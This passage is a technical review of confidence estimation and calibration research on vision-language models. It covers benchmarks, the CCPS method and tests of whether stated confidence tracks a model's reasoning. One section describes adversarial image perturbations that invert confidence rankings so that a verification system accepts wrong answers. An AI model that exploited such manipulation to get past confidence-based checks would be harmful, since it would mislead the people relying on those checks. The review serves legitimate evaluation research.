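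1. They hid a random 80% of the image patches and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed at each word of the description. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. A small D suggests that the model could have written the description without looking.
2. They calculated the average token entropy H of the description with the full image. A low H means that the model had little doubt about which words to write.
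3. They combined the two as log D − log H, and rescaled the result to between 0 and 1.

The training rewards the model for answering correctly, for overall confidence that matches whether the answer is correct, and for visual confidence close to this target. In poor responses, it also adjusts the penalty on each word of the description by up to 10%, penalizing words of low visual certainty more heavily.

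To check the target, the researchers had Gemini 3 Pro grade 1,500 descriptions. The visual certainty score separated correct from incorrect descriptions with an AUROC of 0.746, better than the other measures they tried. But a consistent misreading, such as "pouch" for a bag, can also get a high score, because it can combine a large D with a low H.

Xiao and colleagues trained on 12,000 visual reasoning questions and tested on thirteen benchmarks, mostly of mathematics. For Qwen3-VL-4B, the averages were:

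| Version | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.516 | 0.524 | 0.421 |
| RLCR, one confidence | 0.704 | 0.694 | 0.167 |
| Two confidences, no visual target | 0.701 | 0.682 | 0.164 |
| Two confidences with the visual target | 0.715 | 0.751 | 0.121 |
| Full method | 0.727 | 0.763 | 0.098 |

RLCR, which was developed for language models, accounts for about four-fifths of the reduction in ECE and seven-tenths of the gain in AUROC. The method therefore works well on vision-language models when researchers repeat the training on image questions, though part of the reduction in ECE must come from the large rise in accuracy. The further improvement came from giving the visual confidence its own target, since splitting the confidence in two had no effect by itself.

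The full method also worked on Qwen3-VL-8B, reducing ECE from 0.401 to 0.071. It helped the 4B model much less on MMMU-Pro, where ECE was still 0.335, compared with 0.340 for the best competing method. MMMU-Pro questions require specialist knowledge, and confidence estimates trained largely on mathematics may not extend to them.

One result suggests that the trained confidence depends on the image. When the researchers removed the images from a mathematics benchmark, the trained model's average confidence fell from 0.83 to 0.22. The drop was smaller after RLCR (0.94 to 0.53) and in the untrained model (0.93 to 0.70).

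### Does the stated number depend on the reasoning?

A user who reads a model's reasoning and then its confidence score will probably assume that the score reflects the reasoning. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, using Qwen3-VL before and after VL-Calibration training. They kept the image and question fixed, replaced one part of the response (the description, the reasoning or the answer) with a different version, and recorded the probability the model gave to each possible confidence score.

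To compare the two resulting distributions, P and Q, they used the Jensen–Shannon divergence. With M for the average of P and Q,

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, M)$$

With logarithms to base 2, it is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. Yang and colleagues treated any value up to 0.1 as almost no change. The table shows how often that happened, as a range across four mathematics benchmarks.

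| Part replaced | Qwen3-VL-4B | After VL-Calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Description | About 40% | 82–90% |
| Reasoning | 18–23% | 34–48% |
| Answer | 58–72% | 78–89% |

Replacing the answer often had little effect on the model's stated confidence. *ADVICE*, an earlier study that Yang and colleagues cite, found the same in text-only models, so this weakness seems to come from the method rather than the image input.

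The increase after training is less certain. The trained model states two confidences, one visual and one for reasoning, and the researchers averaged their divergences. A new description might reasonably change only the visual confidence. Averaging would then halve the measured change and push more cases below 0.1. In the 8B model, the figure for descriptions rose only from 64–73% to 70–79%.

The threshold can also allow large changes in confidence. Suppose a model gives the score 9 a probability of 0.68 and the score 2 a probability of 0.32, and a replacement reverses these probabilities. Average confidence drops by 25 points, but the divergence is still just under 0.1. A complete switch from 9 to 10, however, has a divergence of 1, even though the scores are adjacent.

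In another test, Yang and colleagues blocked the model's attention to its own response. Confidence fell slightly as they hid more of the text, up to 75%, then rose when they hid all of it. Across ten benchmarks, the 4B model was on average 4.3 points more confident with its response visible than with it hidden before VL-Calibration training, and 1.2 points less confident with it visible after training.

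Yang and colleagues interpret a difference near zero as a sign that the model ignores its response, but an average can hide large changes in both directions. Suppose a model states a confidence of 0.7 for each of ten answers when it can't read its responses. When it can, it states 0.85 for the seven correct answers and 0.35 for the three wrong ones. The average is 0.7 both times, but reading the responses let the model rank every correct answer above every wrong one. For an overconfident model, a smaller rise in confidence from reading its own responses could be an improvement.

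A further test avoids this problem by comparing correct responses with flawed ones. Another model wrote correct responses to the benchmark questions, and the researchers introduced a single error into the description, the reasoning or the answer. On average, the 4B model's confidence was only 5.9 points higher for the correct versions before training and 5.3 points higher after. For the 8B model, the difference fell from 8.4 to 6.5 points. These small differences are the best evidence that stated confidence misses errors in the response. But the responses with flawed descriptions or reasoning still gave the correct final answer, so a model judging only that answer would have little reason to lower its confidence.

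Yang and colleagues also looked for phrases such as "wait" and "let me recheck", which appeared in 57% of the trained model's responses. They measured confidence just before each phrase and at the end of the sentence, and found no systematic drop. A drop isn't always appropriate, since a model that stops to correct a mistake should become more confident. But some responses contained many such phrases and ended in a wrong answer with a stated confidence of 9 out of 10.

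The trained models still ranked answers well, with an AUROC of about 0.76 on these ten benchmarks. If their confidence depends so little on the response, much of that ability probably comes from the image and the question, as with the probe P(IK). Such a confidence score can identify hard questions to hand to a person, but it would be much less useful for catching a mistake on an easy question.

### Combining stated confidence with token probabilities

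*Instinct vs. Reflection* (Dang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared the confidence a model states with the probability it assigns to the token for its chosen option. The study tested five open models, plus GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, on six multiple-choice benchmarks and asked each model to state a probability for every option.

On the three general benchmarks, the token probability was better than stated confidence at ranking right answers above wrong ones for all seven models. Its average AUROC was 0.89 on MMBench, 0.68 on MMStar and 0.82 on ConBench, compared with 0.66, 0.54 and 0.62 for stated confidence. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.36 on ConBench, so it was usually higher for wrong answers than for right ones. The researchers filled in 50% whenever a model didn't state its confidence, which could have lowered some of the AUROCs for stated confidence.

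The result was the opposite on MMMU-Pro for several open models. For InternVL2.5-4B, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.78, while token probability had an AUROC of 0.32. An AUROC so far below chance may mean there was a problem in reading the option probabilities, particularly since token entropy ranked answers fairly well on MMMU, a related test, in Seifi and colleagues' benchmark.

Dang and colleagues combined the two signals with a logistic regression, a formula that turns several inputs into one probability. Its five inputs are the token probability, the stated confidence, how closely those two agree, the gap between the two most probable options, and the entropy over all the options. The weights cannot be negative, so stronger evidence never lowers the result. A final shift makes the average confidence equal the model's accuracy.

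Combining token probabilities with stated confidence improved calibration a great deal but did not improve ranking overall. GPT-4o's ECE on MMStar was 0.28 from token probabilities, 0.22 from stated confidence, and 0.08 from the two combined. Across the five open models and GPT-4o on the three general benchmarks, the combination's AUROC was higher than that of the better single signal in nine cases and lower in nine. Stated confidence therefore seems to add little to the ranking from token probabilities, and the lower ECE comes mostly from fitting the scores to graded answers.

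The method needs those graded answers, a fixed list of options, and access to the option probabilities. Some closed models provide the probabilities, as GPT-4o did here, but a user who receives only text can't use the method.

### Is calibration the right standard?

*Uncertainty as Perceptual Testimony in Vision-Language Models*, a paper for ICML 2026, argues that researchers should not judge stated confidence mainly by calibration. Calibration suits measurements such as token probabilities, but when a model describes a picture and says "I'm 95% sure," it is giving testimony, like a witness reporting what they saw. We trust witnesses who give reasons, whose confidence fits those reasons, and who become less sure when something undermines them. A model should also give consistent accounts of what it sees and what it reads.

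The paper illustrates this with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 30 image-classification questions. The researchers added noise to the pictures, covered parts of them, challenged the answers in text, or pressed the model without giving a reason. The model cited specific visual details as reasons, but when the image was mildly damaged, its confidence stayed near the maximum even though that evidence had become weaker. The researchers accept that average calibration would reveal the overconfidence, but say it would miss this mismatch between reasons and confidence.

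A defender of calibration can reply that the problem comes from averaging across conditions, and that measuring each condition separately would reveal it. If a model states 95% confidence on slightly noisy pictures and is right 70% of the time, its ECE on those pictures is 0.25. If its accuracy on them is still 95%, its confidence should not fall, however much worse the pictures look. Someone deciding whether to act on an answer also needs to know how often such answers are right, however convincing the model's reasons are.

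This reply is strong when researchers can define the conditions in advance and grade enough answers in each. The testimony argument is stronger for a single unusual picture, where there is no record of graded answers and the user can only examine the model's reasons. But the results from Yang and colleagues give grounds for caution about relying on those reasons, because a model can write plausible reasons that have little influence on its stated confidence. Requiring the reasons and the confidence to agree would help only if the reasons also reflect how the model reached its answer.

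### Closed frontier models

Users of the strongest commercial models may have only the model's written output to judge how confident it is. Most of the available 2026 tests of stated confidence in these models don't involve images, and the results vary widely.

| Test | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Four-option questions | Claude Opus 4.6 | Smoothed calibration error of 0.059 |
| Four-option questions | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Smoothed calibration error of 0.115 |
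| Answering questions as an agent | GPT-5.6 Sol | About 98% stated, about 82% correct |
| Open mathematical conjectures | GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra | 62% stated on average, 10% resolved |

*ConfidenceBench* (2026) found that Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate model but Claude Opus 4.6 had the best Brier score, and that the stated confidence of a smaller model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, had almost no relationship to its accuracy. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol gave nearly all its answers a confidence between 90 and 100, while Claude Fable 5 used more of the scale and was better calibrated.

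In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis and compared its stated chance of resolving each with the outcome. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.092 it would have scored by stating 10% every time. Open research problems are an extreme test, but the result shows that even the strongest models can be overconfident on very hard tasks.

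*Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) tested four models on image questions from MMMU-Pro and found that stated confidence was competitive with other methods only for the strongest model. This fits the good results for o3 and gives some reason to expect stated confidence to work better in frontier models than in the open models tested in VLCB and in Seifi and colleagues' benchmark, where results were modest. The results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 are a reason for caution, though they come from only 30 questions, too few to estimate calibration.

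A user can also tell the model to decline to answer when it is uncertain, instead of asking for a number. Wang and Nalisnick (2026), in *Are Vision Language Models Robust to Classic Uncertainty Challenges?*, found that this instruction made models much more reliable on everyday photographs. The instruction failed on classifying galaxies by shape, where the models lacked the specialist knowledge to recognise which pictures were doubtful.

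## Do the scores respond when the image or the question becomes unclear?

A confidence score should fall when a photograph becomes too dark to make out or a question becomes too vague to answer. Researchers can test this by degrading the input and comparing accuracy and confidence before and after. This degradation is part of the test and is separate from the changes some estimators make to the input to calculate a score.

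When the image or question becomes unclear, accuracy and confidence may fall together, which is what a user needs. If accuracy falls but confidence doesn't, the user gets no warning that the model is making more mistakes. Confidence can also change while the answer stays the same, and that change may be unrelated to whether the answer is right.

A confidence threshold that worked well on clear pictures can fail on dark ones, even if every right answer still gets a higher score than every wrong one. Suppose a model gets 22 of 100 dark pictures right, with a confidence of 0.93 in each right answer and 0.88 in each wrong one. The AUROC is 1, but a system that accepts every answer scored above 0.8 will accept all 78 wrong answers.

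### Damaged photographs

Borszukovszki and colleagues added noise, blur or JPEG compression to photographs at five strengths. They asked GPT-4V, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus 36 easy and 29 hard questions about the photographs, and had the models give a percentage confidence for each answer. On the easy questions, accuracy fell slightly and confidence hardly changed. On the hard questions, the gap between confidence and accuracy grew as the damage got stronger, for every model and every kind of damage.

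In one case GPT-4V correctly reported a tag on a sheep's ear with 95% confidence. After the researchers added some noise, it found nothing unusual on the sheep, again with 95% confidence. Confidence sometimes fell, but too little. As the researchers blurred a picture of a bridge in Kyoto, Claude's stated confidence declined, but it was still at least 60% when Claude mistakenly placed the scene at Lake Como in Italy.

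GPT-4V had the lowest ECE of the three, but it also declined to answer the hard questions much more often, and the researchers left refusals out of both accuracy and confidence. Excluding refusals can lower ECE a good deal. Suppose a model answers 30 questions with 90% confidence and gets 15 right, a gap of 0.4. If it instead declines ten of the questions it got wrong, its accuracy on the rest is 75% and the gap is 0.15, even though it is still 90% confident in the five remaining wrong answers. Declining is a sensible response to an unreadable picture, but the lower ECE doesn't mean the stated percentages became more accurate.

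A separate test of 13 counting questions asked the models for a range with a 95% chance of containing the true number. The models seldom declined to answer, but in most conditions their ranges contained the true number less than a quarter of the time. This was already true for the undamaged pictures, so damaging them made no clear difference.

Borszukovszki and colleagues had no access to these models' token probabilities. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) compared stated confidence with token probabilities in two open models of about 2 billion parameters each. The test used 100 food photographs, each with four dish names to choose from, and six kinds of damage that phone cameras and messaging apps might cause. The table shows Qwen2-VL-2B's results for stated confidence and for the average probability of the tokens in its answer.

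| Condition | Wrong answers per 100 | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 1 | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| Heavy JPEG compression | 5 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Heavy motion blur | 7 | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| Heavy loss of resolution | 8 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Moderate low light | 8 | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| Heavy glare | 13 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Severe low light | 78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

Token probability ranked the answers far better in most conditions. The figure for undamaged pictures is weak evidence because it depends on a single wrong answer. The published error range of 0.86 to 0.97 can't account for how a different mistake would have scored. The rows with 5 to 13 mistakes are more informative, and token probability had the higher AUROC in all of them.

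That advantage disappeared in severe low light. Accuracy fell by 77 percentage points compared with undamaged pictures, while average stated confidence fell by 3 points and average token probability by 6. The other model, SmolVLM, was 97% accurate on undamaged pictures and 42% accurate in severe low light, where its token probability had an AUROC of 0.54. SmolVLM gave a usable stated confidence in only one of five trial attempts, so Ferdous could not make the full comparison. Token probability therefore helped identify occasional mistakes on moderately damaged pictures but was little help when most answers were wrong.

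Ferdous applied temperature scaling fitted on undamaged pictures, which made this overconfidence worse. The method divides the log-odds of every score by a constant, here 0.5. That raises a stated confidence of 0.90 to 0.99, which suits a model with 99% accuracy. In severe low light, it raises 0.87 to 0.98 when accuracy is only 22%, and ECE rose from 0.65 to 0.76. Ferdous recommends checking image quality before the model receives the picture, which would catch this failure without relying on the model's confidence.

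The two models are small, all the pictures show food, and the multiple-choice format didn't let the models decline to answer. Larger models might respond better to darkened images, particularly if they have the option to answer that the image is too dark.

Probes and agreement between samples can also weaken on poor images. In an early comparison, *Reference-free Hallucination Detection for Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2024) tested three ways of detecting false statements about pictures: average token probability, a probe on the model's activations, and a check against other sampled responses. All three worked much less well on blurred images. Most of the data consisted of statements that the models had not written. Blurring a picture changes the model's activations and probabilities but not which of these statements are true, so a probe can lose accuracy even when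 the errors it has to find are the same.

### Unclear questions and mismatched pictures

The question can also make an input unclear. *VLM-UQBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether confidence methods respond to problems in the image, in the question, or in how the two fit together. The benchmark first appeared in February 2026 and has since been revised with newer models.

Its core is 572 pairs of photographs and questions from VizWiz, a dataset that blind people contributed to through a phone app. Five annotators had marked why people might answer each question differently. Wang and colleagues used these marks, and then a check by three experts, to select 150 clear pairs, 150 with a poor photograph, 150 with an invalid or subjective question, and 122 cross-modal pairs, in which the question could refer to several things in the picture or the answer wasn't visible.

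The study tested nine methods developed for text, including token entropy, P(True) and semantic entropy, on six open models and three of Google's Gemini models. Only the four methods that compare sampled answers could be used on the Gemini models. AUROC has a different meaning in this test. It is the chance that an unclear image-question pair gets a higher uncertainty score than a clear one, whether or not the model answers correctly.

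Averaged over the nine models, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.84 for faulty questions, 0.79 for poor photographs and 0.75 for cross-modal pairs. On poor photographs, the AUROC ranged from 0.67 for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 0.87 for Mistral-Small-3.2-24B.

The first version of the benchmark, which used four older models, concluded that one method suits unclear questions and another suits unclear images. The revised results give this less support. In 15 of the 18 combinations of open model and type of problem, semantic entropy was most often the best method. For Gemini, a simpler measure of word overlap between the samples led in seven of the nine combinations. The type of problem affected how well the methods worked more than it affected which method was best.

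P(True) was often higher for unclear inputs than for clear ones. Gemma 4 12B, for example, tended to be more confident in its answers about poor photographs than about clear ones (AUROC 0.29). When the prompt asked for a short phrase, the AUROC rose to 0.79. Refusals may partly explain the lower value. With the original prompt, Gemma declined to answer 71% of the questions about poor photographs. A reply such as "the image is too blurry to tell" may well be true, so a high P(True) for it would be correct, even though it lowers the AUROC.

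Refusals also affected the other scores because they tend to differ in length from ordinary answers. Wang and colleagues therefore tested how well the number of words in the answer could identify the poor photographs by itself. They then recalculated the sampling scores with length held constant and reported the best of the four:

| Model | Semantic entropy | Answer length alone | Best sampling score, length held constant | Refusals on poor photographs |
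|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 71% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.62 | 63% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 51% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 46% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 19% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 8% |

On three of the four models that declined to answer most often, counting the words in the reply worked better than semantic entropy. Users of those models would often learn from the reply that the photograph was poor, so a confidence score would add little. The scores were more useful on Qwen3.5-9B and InternVL3.5-8B, which usually answered anyway. The control for length isn't exact. The researchers scored only the first 20 tokens of each answer, which cut most answers short, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's result rose from 0.51 to 0.66 when they used the full length.

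### Does the score rise, and does it rise for the right answers?

When scores are compared across different photographs, something other than clarity could explain the differences. Wang and colleagues therefore also made 900 clear items less clear, using fifteen types of edit. Seven changed the image, for example with blur, noise or blacked-out pixels. Five changed the question, by adding typing errors, dropping or shuffling words, or having GPT-4o rewrite it as invalid or subjective. The other three, the cross-modal edits, made the question fit several objects, made it refer to something out of view, or covered the part of the image it was about.

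The uncertainty reflection rate (URR) is the share of items whose uncertainty score u goes up when an edit turns the input x<sub>i</sub> into x̃<sub>i</sub>:

$$\mathrm{URR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\bigl[u(\tilde x_i) > u(x_i)\bigr]$$

Scores based on sampling vary a little each time they are computed. Between two sets of samples for the same unedited input, the score rose at a rate of 0.45 to 0.48, just under one half because ties don't count as a rise. The rate for an edited input has to exceed this level to show that the score responds to the edit.

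This comparison covered four models and three sampling scores. Uncertainty rose clearly above chance in 117 of 168 tests with edited images, 61 of 120 with edited questions and 16 of 40 with cross-modal edits. In a stricter comparison, with as many samples in the reference as in the test, only 7 of the 40 cross-modal tests still showed a clear rise.

The rewrites that made a question fit several objects had the least effect. Across seven models, their URR was between 0.46 and 0.55, compared with 0.69 to 0.81 for subjective rewrites. This is the main evidence that the methods miss subtle ambiguity in single items. However, people did not check how many of the rewritten questions were really ambiguous, so some of the weak response may come from questions that remained clear.

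A further experiment removed that doubt by using CLEVR, a dataset of computer-generated scenes with a record of every object. In a scene with one yellow metal object, "What shape is the yellow metal object?" has one correct answer. If the scene also contains a metal object of another shape, removing "yellow" leaves two correct answers. On three models, edits of this kind raised uncertainty in 76% to 88% of cases, counting ties as half. That was 22 to 28 percentage points more often than similar edits that left only one answer.

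The methods can therefore respond to ambiguity when it makes the sampled answers differ. Some of Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers named both matching objects, which also made the answers more varied. If a model names the same object every time, a sampling score will stay low even if several objects fit the question.

A rise in uncertainty is useful only if it is larger for answers that become wrong. Suppose blur raises the uncertainty of every answer by almost the same amount but spoils only half of them. URR is 1, but the rise doesn't help to find the spoiled answers. Wang and colleagues measured this with the hallucination consistency coefficient, the correlation between the change in uncertainty ΔU and whether a correct answer became wrong:

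$$\mathrm{HCC} = \frac{m_1 - m_0}{s}\,\sqrt{p\,(1-p)}$$

Here m<sub>1</sub> is the average change for answers that went from right to wrong, m<sub>0</sub> is the average change for the others, s is the standard deviation of all changes, and p is the share of answers that went from right to wrong. The researchers used CLEVR for this measure too, after removing 138 of its 600 questions because the recorded answer was wrong or more than one answer was possible.

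Some edits caused many errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro counted objects correctly in 88% of the original scenes, but blur changed 54% of all its counting answers from right to wrong. The median HCC was only 0.14 across 1,902 combinations of model, method, edit and question type. HCC was clearly positive in 693 combinations and clearly negative in 115. Wang and colleagues conclude that changes in the scores are a weak guide to hallucination.

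Among answers that were originally correct, the rise in uncertainty identified those that became wrong with a median AUROC of 0.60, compared with 0.69 for the uncertainty on the edited input alone. Semantic entropy reached 0.72, and P(True) was at chance with 0.49. A deployed system has only the blurred picture, so the score on that picture is the more relevant measure. A median of 0.69 is modest, and nearly a third of the combinations had fewer than ten answers that became wrong. Still, HCC alone makes the methods look less useful than they are.

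### When confidence changes and the answer doesn't

A score may also respond to changes in the image that don't affect the answer. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) tested how far this can go in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*. They had full access to four open models with 2 to 12 billion parameters and searched for small changes to each image that would move a confidence score without changing any character of the answer.

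Researchers tested seven scores, including token probability, the probes P(IK) and SAPLMA, and CCPS, on three datasets of questions about images. Each model had 500 correct and 500 incorrect answers per dataset. With the original pictures, the median AUROC of the seven scores was between 0.72 and 0.83, depending on the model and dataset. The researchers then lowered confidence in the correct answers and raised it in the wrong ones. The median fell to 0.09 or less for every model and dataset, so wrong answers nearly always had the higher score. Of the 84 combinations of score, model and dataset, 83 had an AUROC below chance.

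This worked because small changes to a picture can move the confidence score for the same answer over a wide range. Suppose a correct answer originally scores 0.8 and a wrong one 0.5, and these changes can move the first score anywhere between 0.3 and 0.95 and the second anywhere between 0.2 and 0.9. The least favorable changes would then give the correct answer 0.3 and the wrong answer 0.9, reversing their order.

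Getting the AUROC near zero requires knowing which answers are correct, and an outsider usually doesn't know that. In a more realistic version, the researchers treated high original confidence as a sign of a correct answer. They could test only two of the scores fairly this way, and the median AUROC fell to between 0.29 and 0.44, which is worse than chance but far from a complete reversal of the ranking.

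Even when the answer is fixed, the probabilities of the words the model didn't choose can change, which could have explained the whole effect. When the researchers also kept the full next-token probabilities close to their original values, 62% of the effect remained. A system that relied on such a score and was set to accept 10% of wrong answers accepted up to 85% of the wrong answers it had previously rejected. A separate model that checked the answers remained reliable only while the researchers had no access to it.

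These results are a worst case for deliberate manipulation. Earlier work had found similar weaknesses in image classifiers and text-only language models, so images aren't the only cause. Ordinary small changes seem much less harmful. Wang and colleagues lightly re-compressed pictures, trimmed their edges, changed their brightness by 10%, and altered the punctuation or wording of questions without changing their meaning. Uncertainty rose about as often as it did when they sampled a second set of answers to the same input. Their test used scores based on repeated answers, which Khanmohammadi and colleagues left out of their main experiments, so it doesn't show how much everyday changes affect a probe or a token probability.

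## What happened when hidden-state perturbation was moved from text to images?

CCPS had the best text results in its original paper, but on images it scored below probes it had easily beaten on text. Khanmohammadi and colleagues introduced the method in 2025, and many of the same researchers tested it on images in VLCB a year later. Its average AUROC there was 0.63, below P(IK) (0.77), SAPLMA (0.73) and even the Self-Probing prompt (0.66).

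CCPS cannot detect whether an answer came from the image, but this explains only part of the results.

### How CCPS works

CCPS measures how hard it is to make a model change a word it has already chosen. The model itself stays unchanged. For each token t of the answer, the procedure is:

1. Take the final hidden state h, the last activation before the output matrix turns it into next-token probabilities.
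2. Compute the loss −log p(t | h) and its gradient at h. The gradient points in the direction in which the chosen token loses probability fastest.
3. Divide the gradient by its length to get a unit direction d.
4. Move h along d in five equal steps, to distances of 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20, and recompute the next-token probabilities each time.
5. Record 75 numbers about the original and shifted outputs.

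In symbols, the shifted states are

$$h_s = h + 4s\,d, \qquad d = \frac{\nabla_h\left[-\log p(t \mid h)\right]}{\left\lVert \nabla_h\left[-\log p(t \mid h)\right] \right\rVert}, \qquad s = 1,\dots,5$$

Twelve of the 75 numbers, such as the token's probability and the entropy, describe the output before any shift. Three describe the shift as a whole, including the distance at which a different token becomes the most likely. The other 60 are the minimum, maximum, mean and standard deviation of 15 quantities, such as the shifted entropy, over the five steps.

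A small classifier turns these numbers into a probability that the answer is correct. It has 9,542 trainable weights for multiple-choice answers, which are a single token, and about 22,000 for longer answers. The version for longer answers uses convolutional layers that scan the tokens in order and keep each filter's strongest response. Both versions are trained on graded answers. The method needs access to the model's weights and one gradient per token, but no extra sampled answers.

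A simple case shows what the push measures. If u<sub>w</sub> is the output matrix's vector for word w, the gradient is

$$\nabla_h\left[-\log p(t \mid h)\right] = \sum_w p(w \mid h)\,u_w - u_t$$

With only two possible words, "red" and "orange", the push runs straight from the vector for "red" towards the vector for "orange". The answer flips at the distance

$$\varepsilon_{\text{flip}} = \frac{\ln\left(p_{\text{red}}/p_{\text{orange}}\right)}{\lVert u_{\text{red}} - u_{\text{orange}} \rVert}$$

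Suppose the two vectors are 0.2 apart. If "red" has a probability of 0.9, the answer flips at a distance of about 11, between the second and third steps. If "red" has a probability of 0.6, it flips at about 2, before the first step ends. The flip distance therefore depends on the original probabilities and on how far apart the two words are in the output matrix, and the calculation doesn't use the question or the picture again.

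### The results on text

Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested CCPS on four Llama, Qwen and Mistral language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The questions came from MMLU, in multiple-choice and open-ended versions, and from MMLU-Pro, a harder multiple-choice exam. Compared with the strongest earlier method, CCPS reduced ECE by about 55% on average and raised AUROC by 6 points.

The closest competitors were LitCab, which trains one extra layer to adjust the model's token scores, and Calibration-Tuning, which fine-tunes the model to judge its own answers. The table shows AUROC averaged over the four models, with SAPLMA applied to the final layer.

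| Test | CCPS | LitCab | Calibration-Tuning | P(IK) | SAPLMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, multiple choice | 0.812 | 0.720 | 0.589 | 0.515 | 0.499 |
| MMLU-Pro, multiple choice | 0.742 | 0.655 | 0.545 | 0.500 | 0.497 |
| MMLU, open-ended | 0.684 | 0.643 | 0.662 | 0.505 | 0.499 |

Nearly all of the 6-point gain came from multiple choice. CCPS gained about 9 points over the best earlier method for each model on each multiple-choice test, but less than 1 point on open-ended questions, where Calibration-Tuning ranked answers better on two of the four models. VLCB used the open-ended version of CCPS, so the fair comparison for its image results is the open-ended text AUROC of 0.66 to 0.71, not the 0.83 that CCPS reached on its best multiple-choice test.

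The text results also don't establish how much the perturbation contributes. The classifier receives each token's original probability and entropy along with the perturbed values, and the comparison included no method that used the plain probability of the answer. An analysis of the inputs' influence on the classifier found that the original entropy was important, as were several measures taken after the perturbation. Testing a classifier that uses only the twelve unperturbed values would show whether the perturbation adds anything.

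P(IK) and SAPLMA were close to guessing on nearly every text test, which is surprising given how well P(IK) had done on trivia for Kadavath and colleagues. Each SAPLMA variant seems to have given nearly all the answers in a test the same label. Llama-3.1-8B answered about 34% of the MMLU-Pro questions correctly, and the three SAPLMA variants classified about 37% of its answers correctly, roughly what they would get by calling every answer right. On the open-ended test, one variant classified 67% of the answers correctly, close to what it would get by calling them all wrong, and another classified 30% correctly, close to what it would get by calling them all right.

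These probes apparently gave the same verdict every time. The researchers used the same training settings for all methods, which may not have suited the probes. Whatever the cause, P(IK) and SAPLMA were very weak baselines in the text paper.

### The results on images

CCPS's performance varied widely across the five vision-language models in VLCB. The table also lists each model's underlying language model and the average length of its answers in the training data.

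| Model | Language model inside | Words per training answer | AUROC | ECE | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | Vicuna | 2.7 | 0.729 | 0.163 | 0.220 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | DeepSeek | 8.4 | 0.709 | 0.077 | 0.221 |
| Gemma-3-27B | Gemma 3 | 4.4 | 0.685 | 0.090 | 0.221 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | Qwen3 | 29.6 | 0.582 | 0.147 | 0.238 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3 | 1.1 | 0.449 | 0.287 | 0.456 |
| Average | | | 0.631 | 0.153 | 0.271 |

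On the first three models, CCPS ranked answers about as well as it had on open-ended text questions, and on LLaVA-NeXT it slightly outperformed SAPLMA and InternalInspector. It was much weaker on InternVL3.5 and failed on Qwen3-VL, where it tended to score wrong answers higher than right ones. Its Brier score on Qwen3-VL was 0.456, far worse than the 0.25 from assigning every answer a confidence of 0.5.

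CCPS lost its lead on images mainly because the other methods scored higher there than on text. Between the open-ended text test and VLCB, CCPS's average AUROC fell by 0.05, while P(IK)'s rose by 0.26 and SAPLMA's by 0.23. Both probes would have overtaken CCPS even if its own score had not changed.

Differences in how the papers calculated AUROC probably contributed to this. The text paper calculated it within each exam subject and averaged the results. VLCB's main figures pool all seven datasets, which favours methods that can recognise a hard type of question. P(IK) and SAPLMA use the whole hidden state, several thousand numbers that can reflect the topic and the kind of picture. CCPS reduces each token to 75 numbers about the output probabilities and the perturbation, none of which directly records what the question was about.

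Based on VLCB's counts of right and wrong answers, rating every LLaVA-NeXT answer by the average accuracy of its dataset would give a pooled AUROC of 0.77. That matches P(IK) and exceeds CCPS, which scored 0.73, so P(IK)'s lead on this model may be weak evidence that it better separates right from wrong answers to similar questions.

### What went wrong on Qwen3-VL?

Weak baselines and pooling can explain why CCPS lost its lead, but not why its scores on Qwen3-VL were so bad. The published totals narrow down what happened. The Brier score is approximately the average squared gap between score and accuracy, plus the spread of outcomes among answers with similar scores. For a model that is right 68.7% of the time, the spread is at most 0.215, so the average squared gap must be at least about 0.24. The ECE, which is the average gap, is 0.287. If every answer had a gap of that size, the squared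 gaps would average only 0.08.

The error must therefore be concentrated in some of the answers, with gaps of roughly 0.8 or more. Since most of Qwen3-VL's answers are correct, the most likely explanation is that CCPS gave scores near 0 to a large group of answers that were nearly all correct.

POPE's yes-or-no questions are one group of about the right size, making up 29.5% of the test. Qwen3-VL answers 88.7% of them correctly. If CCPS scored every POPE answer 0 and every other answer about 0.6, ECE would be 0.26 and the Brier score 0.43, close to the reported values. If it also ranked the non-POPE answers with an AUROC of 0.66, as it did for the Qwen models on open-ended text, the pooled AUROC would be 0.45, matching the reported figure.

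This reconstruction is based on totals, and other patterns would fit them too. The figures are also averages over five training runs, so one or two failed runs could have caused much of the poor performance. Still, CCPS could work normally on most of the datasets and score below chance when the results are pooled.

### Does the push come too late to test the image?

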